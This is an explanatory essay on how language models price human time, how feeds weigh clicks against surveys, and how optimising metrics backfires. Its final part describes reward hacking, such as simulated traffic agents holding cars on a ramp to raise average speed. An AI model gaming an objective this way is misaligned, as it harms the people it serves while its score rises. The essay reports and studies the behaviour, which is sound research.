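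When an agent's objective is written as a formula, dividing the weight on time by the weight on money gives its value of time. A language model has no such formula to read, so researchers infer the price from its choices, as they do with drivers.

### Finding the price at which a model accepts

*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025; published in Communications of the ACM in 2026) tested six models as assistants that make all of a user's decisions. In the main scenario, the user has just arrived for a prepaid appointment and is offered a partial refund for waiting. They have no other commitments that day, and the waiting room has snacks and a bathroom. The model must accept or decline the offer for them with only a yes or no.

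The researchers kept the wait at 60 minutes, varied the refund in 100 steps from €0.10 to €1,000, and repeated the questions five times because a model's answers can vary. They then fitted a logistic curve to the answers. In its simplest form, the curve is:

chance of accepting = 1 / [1 + exp(−(a + b × refund))]

The price of the wait is −a/b, the refund at which the chance of acceptance reaches 50%. If a is −4 and b is 0.8, the price is €5, and the model accepts a €3 refund about 17% of the time and a €7 refund about 83%. Likewise, drivers in the toll-road example split evenly at the toll that exactly offset the time saved.

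The method assumes that a larger refund never makes acceptance less likely, but for some models it did. DeepSeek V3, for example, tended to reject refunds of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000. Most models also turned down some offers of free money, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When asked why, they often replied that the offer was suspicious. People tend to react to free money the same way.

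### Six models in a waiting room

The table shows what each model required for the 60-minute wait, first with the original wording and then with three variations. In one, the user describes the situation in the first person. In another, the model gives its reasoning before it answers. The last is a Dutch translation.

| Model | Original | First person | Reasoning first | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
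| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.19 | under €0.10 | €0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 | €0.92 | €1.72 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.41 | €1.51 | €2.59 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 | €3.23 | €10.88 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.93 | €0.55 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €6.74 | €10.50 | €29.99 |

With the original wording, the highest price was 55 times the lowest. These prices are payments for accepting a delay. Like the Danish drivers, people usually ask for much more to accept a delay than they would pay to avoid one, which makes the low prices here even more surprising.

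Gemini and Llama accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1. For Gemini, that is the same 20 cents an hour as before. Llama had required 96 cents for a one-hour wait, so its price hardly changed when the wait was five times as long.

Llama's price barely changed when the researchers varied the type of appointment or mentioned the user's gender, but in Chinese the model refused every refund up to €1,000. Higher living costs probably don't explain such changes, because prices also rose in languages whose speakers do not generally face higher costs than English speakers. While checking their code, Cedro and colleagues found that in one case changing a single space turned Gemini's acceptance into a refusal.

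The researchers tested models that are now old, and they did not ask people the same questions. Some users with an empty day might accept €2 to sit in a waiting room for an hour. But Claude's price differs between English and Dutch even though the user's situation is the same, so at least one of the two prices must be wrong for any particular user.

### GPT-4o as a driver

*Valuing Time in Silicon* (Yan, Liu and Yin, 2025), a study of GPT-4o, came to a much more favourable conclusion. The researchers gave the model a survey that Calfee, Winston and Stempski had used with American car commuters. It asks respondents to rank 13 versions of a drive that differ in toll, travel time and whether there are trucks on the road. The prompt told GPT-4o that it was the driver and specified the purpose of the trip and the driver's wage, sex, age and education. The researchers collected 60 rankings for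 each combination of these details and estimated the value of time with a logit model for rankings.

With the original tolls, GPT-4o's average value of time was $7.92 an hour. The human estimates, adjusted for inflation, ranged from $6.02 to $10.56. GPT-4o's value of time was higher for business trips than for leisure trips, as it is for people, but only by 10% to 14%.

The model's value of time rose slowly with income, from $6.74 for a driver earning $15 an hour to $8.77 for one earning $50. This implies an income elasticity of about 0.22. Yan and colleagues found elasticities below 0.3 throughout, and consider them well below those of people. But the median in Binsuwadan and colleagues' later review of human studies was 0.23, so the model's response to income may be less unusual than Yan and colleagues suggest.

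GPT-4o responded much more strongly to the tolls. The researchers repeated the survey with higher tolls and the same travel times. For a woman in her twenties with a degree, who earns $25 an hour and is travelling on business, their regression implies a value of time of about $8 an hour with the original tolls and $43 with the highest ones, which were about seven times as high. People's survey answers also shift in this direction, so the model may be imitating a human weakness. But the close match at $7.92 depends on using the same tolls as the human survey.

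The human benchmark may be too low, because Californian drivers' real choices implied much higher values of time than this survey did. An agent that values time at $7.92 an hour would refuse to pay a $4 toll to save 15 minutes, which works out to $16 an hour, even if the driver values time at $20 an hour and would want the toll paid.

### Why one study finds agreement and the other disorder

The two studies got fairly similar results for GPT-4o, which valued an hour of driving at $7.92 and an hour in the waiting room at €5.32. The waiting-room figure varied between €2.49 and €10.88 across all the changes of wording, context and language. Cedro and colleagues could detect this variation because they compared models with one another and with their own answers to reworded questions. Yan and colleagues compared an average with a range of human averages, which hides such variation.

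The tasks also differ in how much information they give the model. It can infer a good deal about a reasonable answer from a driver's wage and a list of 13 prices, but almost nothing from a single offer to an unknown user. Playing a described person may also be easier for a model than deciding for a stranger. The 2025 review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* reports similar success in a study by Fulman and colleagues, where a model played a driver looking for parking. The model made human-like trade-offs between time and cost and responded to the driver's income and age.

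A model could therefore be useful for predicting how an average group of people will answer a survey, but still estimate poorly what an hour is worth to the person it is working for. Yan and colleagues' study covers only one model and American data, so it cannot show whether other models would match people as closely.

### The price of an hour in 193 countries

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) repeated the waiting-room test with newer models and specified which country the user was in. It covered five models and 193 countries, with refunds from $1 to $25 and three wordings of the prompt. The table gives average prices for the 60-minute wait. Its last column gives the share of the variation between countries that a straight-line relationship with mean income explains.

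| Model | Africa | South America | Europe | Explained by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $16.80 | $20.70 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $3.00 | $6.60 | 82% |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $1.60 | $6.30 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $6.50 | $8.80 | 39% |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $15.40 | $18.50 | 24% |

All five models put the highest average price on Europeans' time. Four put the lowest on Africans' time, and Mistral put the lowest on South Americans' time. At these averages, GLM would accept a $4 refund for a user in Africa but decline it for one in Europe.

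That could suit both users if $4 is worth more to the African user, although whether a person's time should count for less because they are poorer is a separate moral question. Country is also a crude guide to an individual's income, so an agent might put the low price on the time of a well-paid engineer in Nairobi and the high price on that of a student in Zurich.

Income does not explain all the differences. He and colleagues also predicted each country's price from its economic output per person, adjusted for living costs. DeepSeek and GLM valued time below that prediction in every South American country in the comparison, while GPT-5.4 Mini valued it above the prediction in more than half of them. These results show only how a model values time in one country relative to others, because the prediction comes from the model's own prices.

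The prompt's wording again made a large difference to some models' prices. With one version, Mistral's price reached the $25 limit for all 193 countries, and Claude Haiku's did for most. The researchers left that version out when they calculated how well income explained Mistral's prices. DeepSeek's and GLM's prices varied much less with the wording.

The limits on the refund hide some of the differences between countries. The researchers recorded any price above $25 as $25 and any price below $1 as $1, so GLM's African average of $1.10 is probably too high. When a model's answers are inconsistent, the measured price can also depend on which refunds the researchers test. In a pilot, Mistral's price for a user in Afghanistan ranged from $12.30 to more than $25, depending on how many refunds they tried and how they spaced them.

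The pilot also included Gemini 3.5, which priced the hour at less than $1 for a user in Afghanistan and about $24 for one in Switzerland, the widest gap of any model in the pilot. The researchers dropped Gemini from the main study because its long reasoning made it expensive. Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 Mini are smaller models, so their results may not apply to their makers' strongest ones. The same University of Antwerp group ran both this study and the first waiting-room study, using the same scenario, so this one is not an entirely independent check.

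### Are newer models more consistent?

A larger test of hotel bookings suggests that better models choose more consistently but do not converge on the same preferences. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotel rooms, each shown in two orders. Five small models took the first option listed at least 88% of the time, so whoever arranged the list would largely decide what they booked. More capable models generally responded more predictably to price and quality, but capability did not predict how much they would pay for quality.

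The models with reliable estimates would pay between $68 and $1,071 more a night for a hotel with one extra point on a ten-point review score. Published estimates for people range from $0 to about $61. The figure was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for the smaller Mini version and $500 for Nano, the smallest. A company that switched its booking agent to a smaller model to save money could therefore change how much its customers spend on hotels. Kireyev did not include travel or waiting time among the hotels' features, so the test cannot show whether newer models value time more consistently. Neither this test nor the waiting-room studies include the GPT-6 models.

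All these results come from hypothetical offers, as in the human surveys that often misstate what people really choose. Any gap between a model's test answers and its real choices would have a different cause. People may answer differently when they have to pay or wait themselves, but a model never does either, so there would be no reason to expect different answers if it received exactly the same text in a test and in a real booking. But a working agent also reads web pages, earlier messages and advertisements, and much smaller changes than these moved the prices in the waiting-room studies. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) reports a related weakness in leading models, using a decision task originally designed for people. The models were sensitive to nudges, which are changes in how options appear that steer a choice without removing any of them.

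In at least one experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents running Claude bought and sold employees' belongings without asking their users to approve the deals. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* (2026) reports that 69 employees each had a $100 budget and that the agents made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted and what prices they had in mind. The employees exchanged the goods afterward, so the agents' choices had consequences, but the agents were pricing belongings, not time.

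### What the agent knows about its user

An assistant that has worked for someone for months should know more about them than which country they live in. Extra information does change a model's choices, but sometimes far too much. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), another study from the Antwerp group, three models chose hotel rooms in Hong Kong. Without any information about the user, Gemini 3.1 Pro would pay HK$849 for access to the hotel's club, about twice the HK$437 that human guests would pay. After seeing three past choices in which the user took the more expensive room, it would pay about ten times its earlier amount.

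When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, the figure rose to HK$92,562, although no room in the test cost more than HK$3,200. Willingness to pay is a ratio with the weight on price as its denominator, so it becomes enormous when a model gives price almost no weight. Ignoring price is a reasonable response to that description, but it makes the figure useless as a valuation. For a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheapest room, even if a slightly more expensive one was much better.

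The room descriptions also mattered. When Reusens and colleagues removed the details about breakfast and evening cocktails at the club, the amount Llama 3.3 70B would pay for access fell by more than half. A hotel could exploit this by writing more about whatever it wants to sell.

Another approach is to ask an AI model for a person's value of time and then correct it using that person's choices. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) gave a model a short profile of a traveller and asked how much that person would pay to save an hour, and how much extra they would pay to use one kind of transport rather than another. The answers served as a starting estimate in a logit model, which was updated after each choice the traveller made.

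In a survey of Swiss travellers, the model's starting estimate predicted 62.5% of choices correctly, compared with 25.8% for a system that began with no information and 70.3% for one that had learned from more than 1,000 other travellers. On records of real trips in London, the figures were 61.9%, 21.6% and 78.3%. A survey of about six people matched the model's accuracy on the Swiss data and exceeded it on the London trips. The model was also overconfident. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range instead of a single figure, they had to make the range about 16 times as wide before the system could learn properly from the traveller's choices.

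On the London trips, after seeing the traveller make one choice, the system that started with no information was as accurate as the one that started with the model's guess. The guess still improved estimates of how likely each choice was, but most of its advantage was gone after that one trip.

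## Should an AI system learn from what users do or from what they say?

An AI system should learn from both, because surveys can show what a click means, and clicks cover the many cases that surveys miss. Developers of social media feeds have relied mainly on behaviour, while many of their critics want them to give more weight to what users say. In transport, researchers often trust behaviour more than surveys. Brownstone and Small, for example, trusted drivers' real choices on toll roads over their survey answers. These views conflict less than they seem to, because paying a toll and clicking on a post are very different kinds of behaviour.

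### Why a click is weaker evidence than a toll

Platforms call actions such as clicking, replying and watching "engagement". Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, report that Twitter (now X) ranked posts in April 2023 by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would reply or linger on a post for at least two minutes. A platform that ranks posts this way treats engagement as revealed preference, assuming that people who linger on a post want more like it.

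A driver who pays a $4 toll gives up money she could spend on something else, and she can see both the price and the free alternative. Someone who lingers on a post gives up a little time, often without deciding to. The feed also influences the behaviour it records. A user can click only on what it shows her, so if it is full of arguments, she will mostly click on arguments, and those clicks then affect what she sees next.

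Even when users choose a setting deliberately, their choice depends on how the company presents it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal Meta document about an option to hide the number of likes on posts. When users had to turn the option on, 0.72% hid the numbers, but when the numbers were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. Few of these users can have had a firm preference.

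Habit also makes clicks a weaker guide to preferences, although habitual use is not necessarily harmful. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* estimates how much people's social media use depends on habit and how much on learning from rewards. A first sample suggested a link between habit and well-being, but it did not appear in a second sample of more than 1,500 users.

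### How use can rise while welfare falls

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might refill it, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

Their model gives each user a reflective side and an impulsive side. The user views posts one after another. While she still wants to be there, each post is worth v to her reflective side, and costs her W, the value of what she could be doing instead. After each post, there is a probability q that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to her, but each post has a probability p of tempting her into viewing the next one anyway. On average, she views 1/(1 − q) posts that she wants and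 then p/(1 − p) that she does not:

average session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, she views five posts that she wants and gains two units from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its posts more tempting but no better.

| Probability of temptation, p | Posts viewed per session | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
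| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 15 | 0 |
| above 10/11 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, she stops visiting because her reflective side knows that a visit would leave her worse off. A platform that wanted the longest sessions would set p to 10/11. Its user would view three times as many posts as she wanted and gain nothing from the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens for any values of v, W and q that make the platform worth visiting, provided that the platform can change only p.

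The platform cannot detect the problem from average session length. If better posts raise q from 0.8 to 0.9 and nothing tempts the user to stay too long, she views ten posts instead of five and her welfare doubles to 20. If q stays at 0.8 and p rises to 5/6, she also views ten posts, but her welfare halves to 5.

Even without temptation, people may spend more time on something that helps them less. A long series of instructional videos can hold someone's interest longer than one short video that answers her question, while giving her less for her time. An AI assistant that spreads an answer over ten messages could have the same effect.

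Tempting content is not always bad, since it may also be more enjoyable. If v rises with temptation, so that v = 3 + 0.8p, welfare peaks at 11 when p is 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.93.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model produces these results even though they assume that the company running the platform wants only to help its users and mistakes their behaviour for their preferences. But they also assume that the reflective side is always right about what is good for the user, which is a value judgment. Someone who planned to study all evening and watched comedy instead may have needed the break.

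### What Twitter's ranking showed people

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 to find out whether people want what an engagement ranking shows them. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see others like it.

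Users rated the tweets from Twitter's ranking slightly higher overall than those in the chronological list (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Across all topics, the ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47). The ranked political tweets expressed more hostility towards the other side (by 0.24) and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

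Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with its ranking than with a chronological list. For political tweets, then, greater use went with a lower opinion of the content, as can happen in the model. This was not true of tweets as a whole, so the audit does not justify ignoring engagement altogether.

Milli and colleagues then ranked tweets by stated preference, selecting the ten that each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 they had rated. This list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from including fewer tweets from the other side. The list contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other. People who choose their own political reading may therefore end up with a more one-sided view.

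That result may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. Users might welcome polite tweets from their opponents if the pool contained more of them. Nobody used the new list for a month, so the comparison also could not show whether people would be happier with it after that long.

### Replies and likes

Some kinds of engagement reflect what people want better than others do. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. They asked users how important they considered 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to identify the same values in posts.

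People tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The average correlation between a person's values and those in posts from the accounts they followed was 0.30. But the correlation with the values that X's ranking promoted from among those posts was −0.15 (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). In a repeat of the study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Replies may explain part of the mismatch. The posts people liked and reposted mostly matched their values, but their replies showed almost no such pattern, and Democrats' replies leaned slightly the other way. People often reply to disagree. Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At the maximum weight, replies would make up about two thirds of the weighted total if every other action counted the same as a like.

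A user who argues with a post could therefore lead the feed to show her more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation directly, and their data on individual behaviour cover only 961 actions by 149 people. If they are right, X could reduce the problem without surveys by giving replies less weight.

### What surveys get wrong

When people answer a survey, they may describe the person they would like to be. Someone might ask for more articles on foreign policy and fewer celebrity videos, and still be better off with a video after a hard day at work. People can also have good reasons for viewing content they say they dislike. A user who does not want to see posts about storms should still read about one heading for her town.

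Asking users about single posts can miss a problem with the whole session. A user may be glad she saw each of 60 posts and still regret the hour she spent on them. Similarly, users' votes between two chatbot answers don't reveal a delay that both answers share.

Users' answers also depend on how the question is asked. Platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that people often answer differently when asked whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world. On five-point scales, hardly anyone chooses less than a four, so YouTube used a scale whose middle option was already "very good". A company can also choose a question because it likes the answers. Former Facebook employees said the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

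The most serious practical problem with asking users is that few of them answer. A feed has to rank far more posts than its users will rate, so platforms train models to predict how users would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variation. Buttons such as "see less like this" do not make up for the missing answers, because on most platforms only a few percent of users ever use them.

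### Using surveys to interpret behaviour

Five of the seven platforms that Cunningham and colleagues brought together for a workshop already used surveys about individual posts. A platform typically asks users about a small random sample of posts and trains a model to predict the answers from users' behaviour and the posts' content. It then applies the model to every post and adds the predicted answer to the ranking score.

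Asking users what they want can correct the weights on different kinds of behaviour. Suppose users say they want more posts like the one they are looking at 50% of the time on average, 70% when they have liked it, and 40% when they have replied to it. A ranking calibrated to these answers would count a like in a post's favour and a reply against it, even though both are engagement.

Facebook used signals such as clicks on the X that hides a post to predict what people would dislike. It found that doing so raised a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3%. In a 15-day test, it used predicted answers to the same survey question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

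Surveys can also help a platform tell chips from salad. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they want to spend on the platform and comparing their answers with the time they actually spend. If someone wants to view five posts and typically views nine, the four extra posts imply that p is 0.8. But the platform should not aim only to minimise regretted time, because people who never visit also have no regretted time.

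Another approach is to ask people about their values once, rather than about each post. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants' answers to a questionnaire set the weights for ranking tweets from their own feeds. They then saw this ranking beside Twitter's engagement ranking, with neither labeled. One questionnaire can cover every post, but a general question about values may encourage people to describe their ideals.

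Longer-term behaviour is another check. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some of its quality filters for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. Returning to a website next month is a more deliberate choice than watching the next video, so it is better evidence of preference. But it shows only that people expect to gain something from their visits. The user in the table, for example, keeps coming back while her welfare falls from 10 to 1.

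These methods resemble the pooled models of transport economics, but they use survey answers differently. On State Route 91, both kinds of data contained the same trade-off between time and money, so researchers could check one against the other. In a feed, the model usually learns to predict survey answers from behaviour, so its predictions inherit any bias in those answers, including people's tendency to describe their ideals.

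A platform that adds predicted engagement to predicted survey answers also has to choose a weight for each. Suppose a user would either watch a video for ten minutes, with a 40% chance of calling it worth her time, or read an article for four minutes, with an 80% chance. The article ranks higher only if the platform counts one "worth my time" answer as equal to more than 15 minutes of use. Neither the survey nor the usage records can show how many minutes an answer should count for, because the user never chose between minutes of use and good ratings.

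### Effects on other people

What people want for themselves may be bad for others, whether they express it in clicks or in surveys. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 2024 report, therefore counts an assistant as misaligned if it favours its user disproportionately at society's expense, even when it does what the user asks.

A large experiment suggests that the interests of users and society can differ. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to the platforms' normal rankings or to one of five alternatives, which promoted content such as constructive posts or reliable news.

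On average, the alternatives reduced the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Users also rated their experiences slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The ranking that added news had one of the largest effects on both measures. A company that considered only user satisfaction would reject that ranking, although other citizens might benefit from the drop in hostility.

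Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. X's ranking was evidently not maximizing the time these people spent there, so a platform may sometimes be able to reduce hostility without reducing the time people spend on it. The experiment changed feeds only on desktop computers, and it could not test what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed and people began to write different posts.

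Preferences also cannot settle who should get something scarce. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) describes a school that uses a model to choose students for extra help with an exam. If the model picks the students most likely to pass because of the help, it ignores how much passing would matter to each of them. Asking the students would reveal this, but if most want a place, the school must still decide whose benefit counts for more.

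### Satisfied preferences and well-being

Even if a system knew exactly what its users wanted, giving it to them might not make their lives better. In the well-being chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Tomašev, Ktena and colleagues (2024) distinguish three theories of well-being. Hedonism equates it with the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theories equate it with getting what one wants, which, depending on the version, means either what people actually choose or what they would want if they were well informed and had time to think. According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge and close relationships, are good for people whether or not they want them.

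Someone cancels dinner with a friend and spends a pleasant evening talking to an AI companion. A hedonist would judge the evening by how it felt. A desire theorist would ask whether she would choose it again after thinking it over. An objective list theorist might count the missed dinner as a loss even if she would choose the same evening again. A company that asks "Did you enjoy this?" is therefore using a different theory of welfare from one that asks "Is this how you wanted to spend your time?" Willingness to pay, the standard measure in transport, fits the desire theories.

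Nobody can observe well-being directly under any of these theories, so researchers need proxies. A proxy has high construct validity if it is closely related to the thing it stands for. Tomašev and colleagues note that the easiest proxies to measure often have low validity. Income is one example, and even health can be a weaker proxy than it seems. In a study of people near the end of life, illness explained only 20% of the variation in their reported well-being.

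A proxy can also hide harm because people adapt. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately made a search engine worse. Users changed how they searched and found what they needed just as often, so the success rate did not reflect that they had to work around the system's weaknesses.

A proxy closely related to well-being may still be a poor target. Even if people who message their friends more are happier, prompting everyone to send more messages may not make them happier, because happy people may just be more sociable. To find out, a company has to run an experiment and measure well-being itself.

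Such experiments have to be very large. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to a ranking usually shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations within one to six months. A simple comparison would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, but only 3,739 people answered their final survey, so they could have missed a small effect. The average effect can also be near zero even if a few people are seriously affected. For example, diet videos may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder.

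### When an agent makes the choice

Behaviour is even harder to interpret when an AI agent acts for the user. A user's choice of a slow flight to save $40 is evidence about the value of her time, but if her agent books the flight without asking, the booking is evidence about the agent instead. A company that trained its next agent on such bookings would pass on the first agent's value of time as if it were the users' own.

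Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, prove a related result about taxes. A worker who sets her own hours stops when the benefit of working a little more equals the burden. If a tax then leads her to work slightly less, the change in hours barely affects her welfare. But if an agent has scheduled more work than she wants, the same reduction makes her better off, and if it has scheduled too little, she is worse off. The government sees the same fall in income in all three cases.

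They also tested five language models in 4,500 runs, with options that listed working hours, after-tax income, fatigue and an overall score for the worker. When the models' only task was to serve the worker, they always chose the highest-scoring option. When the instructions added a conflicting goal, Claude still mostly chose that option. GLM usually chose less work than was best for the worker, GPT-mini usually chose more, and Qwen erred in both directions. The meaning of records of what workers did would therefore depend on which model had made the choices.

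An assistant could recover some of the lost evidence by letting its user choose. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that assistants offer several plans with different trade-offs, mainly to give people more control over their lives. If one plan costs $40 more and saves two hours, the user's choice is also evidence of how much she values her time, although the assistant still decides which plans she sees.

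## What happens when a system maximises the metric?

A system that maximises a metric can leave people worse off, even if the metric used to be a good guide to their welfare. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the objective as written while doing badly on what its designers wanted. It can happen even when the valuation is correct, because a value of time holds only for small savings that leave safety, comfort and everything else unchanged. Training favours whichever behaviours score highest, including those that change safety, comfort and other conditions.

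Suppose the question-answering company values its users' time at $20 an hour and trains a model to answer faster. Every ten seconds saved is worth 5.6 cents. The first ten-second cut removes repetition that nobody misses, so the user gains the full 5.6 cents. The second removes an example worth 4 cents to the user, leaving a net gain of 1.6 cents. The third removes a warning worth 15 cents, for a net loss of 9.4 cents. Each cut raises the score by the same amount, so the system makes all three. The user ends up about two cents worse off, even though the company valued time correctly.

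### Cars held on a ramp

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) showed how this can happen in simulated traffic. Cars join a highway from a ramp. Most follow a standard model of human driving, while a neural network sets how hard the rest accelerate or brake. The researchers trained networks of different sizes by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to raise its score. They wanted short commutes and gentle acceleration, but in one version the score used average speed in place of commute time.

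Small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, and they no longer had to brake for merging traffic, so the average speed rose. But the average commute became longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

Suppose nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp each have two miles to go. If the tenth car merges, all ten drive at 40 mph and arrive in three minutes. If it stays on the ramp, the other nine drive at 60 mph and arrive in two. While those nine are driving, the average speed of all ten cars is 54 mph instead of 40. But if the tenth car has to wait there for half an hour, the average trip takes at least (9 × 2 + 30)/10 = 4.8 minutes instead of three.

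A stopped car can pull the average speed down only so far, because its speed is zero however long it stands there, but it can raise the average travel time without limit. This difference hardly matters when all the cars are moving at similar speeds, so a planner comparing two ordinary road designs could safely use average speed.

### Three kinds of error

Pan and colleagues distinguished three kinds of faulty objective. The first gives a factor the wrong weight, such as too small a penalty for acceleration, which increases carbon emissions. The second uses the wrong concept, such as speed instead of commute time. The third has the wrong scope, as when a city monitors traffic only on highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

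They tested nine faulty objectives in four simulations: the traffic model, a city's COVID restrictions, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin treatment for a patient with diabetes.

| Simulation | Kind of error | Fault in the objective | Did larger networks do worse on the real goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weight | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Weight | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
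| Traffic | Concept | Speed instead of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Weight | Too little weight on health | No |
| COVID | Concept | No political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Atari | Weight | Too small a penalty for jerky movement | No |
| Atari | Concept | Survival without shooting instead of points | No |
| Insulin | Concept | Medical risk instead of total cost | Yes, gradually |

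Three of the four wrong weights did no harm as the networks grew, compared with one of the four wrong concepts. This is probably because an objective with a wrong weight still includes everything that matters, so the system loses points for neglecting any of it. But a wrong weight that is harmless in a weak system may do harm in a stronger one. When Pan and colleagues trained an Atari network for longer with too small a penalty for jerky movement, its performance on the real goal improved at first and then declined.

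In the other Atari case, the metric and the goal rose together. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also earned them points for passing checkpoints. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions early. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but a real government might have faced unrest for imposing strict rules before people saw many signs of infection.

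Whether the insulin case is a failure depends on whose goal is used. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure for a patient who cannot afford the safest treatment. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later used the same simulator, but with health as the goal and the cost of insulin in the faulty metric.

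In four of the five harmful cases, performance on the real goal fell sharply once the network reached a certain size. A developer who tested only a smaller version would have had little warning.

### Proxies that work only under ordinary behaviour

Checking that a metric and a goal usually rise and fall together does not rule out reward hacking. The two were strongly correlated in most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, and reward hacking still occurred.

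Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a metric with ordinary behaviour in mind. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so records of ordinary traffic contain almost no evidence about what would happen if they did. The researchers therefore define a proxy as a metric that correlates with the goal under some known behaviour. Reward hacking, in their definition, occurs when maximising the proxy leads to a worse result on the goal than that behaviour did. In their traffic simulation, cars trained to maximise speed did about 25 times worse on total commute time than cars driven normally.

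They also proved how much improvement a designer can count on. If the metric and the goal have a correlation of r under ordinary behaviour, then:

gain in goal ≥ (1/r) × [gain in metric − √((1 − r²) × D)]

Both gains are in standard deviations, measured under ordinary behaviour. D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the system departs from that behaviour. It is zero if nothing changes and becomes very large if the system often does something that used to be rare.

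Suppose r is 0.8. If the metric improves by one standard deviation and D is 1, the goal improves by at least (1/0.8) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.5 standard deviations. Now suppose training increases the share of time the cars spend stopped on the ramp from 0.1% to 50%, but they otherwise drive as before. D is then about 249, and the metric would have to improve by more than 9.5 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement in the goal.

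### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that under certain conditions, maximising an objective that omits anything people care about eventually does unlimited harm. They assume that people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but that the objective rewards only some of them. They also assume that the system raises its score as far as it can, and that the attributes draw on limited shared resources, so beyond some point the system can increase one only by reducing another.

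If the system settles into a final state, every attribute that the metric omits must end at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute, and score higher, so it would not yet have settled.

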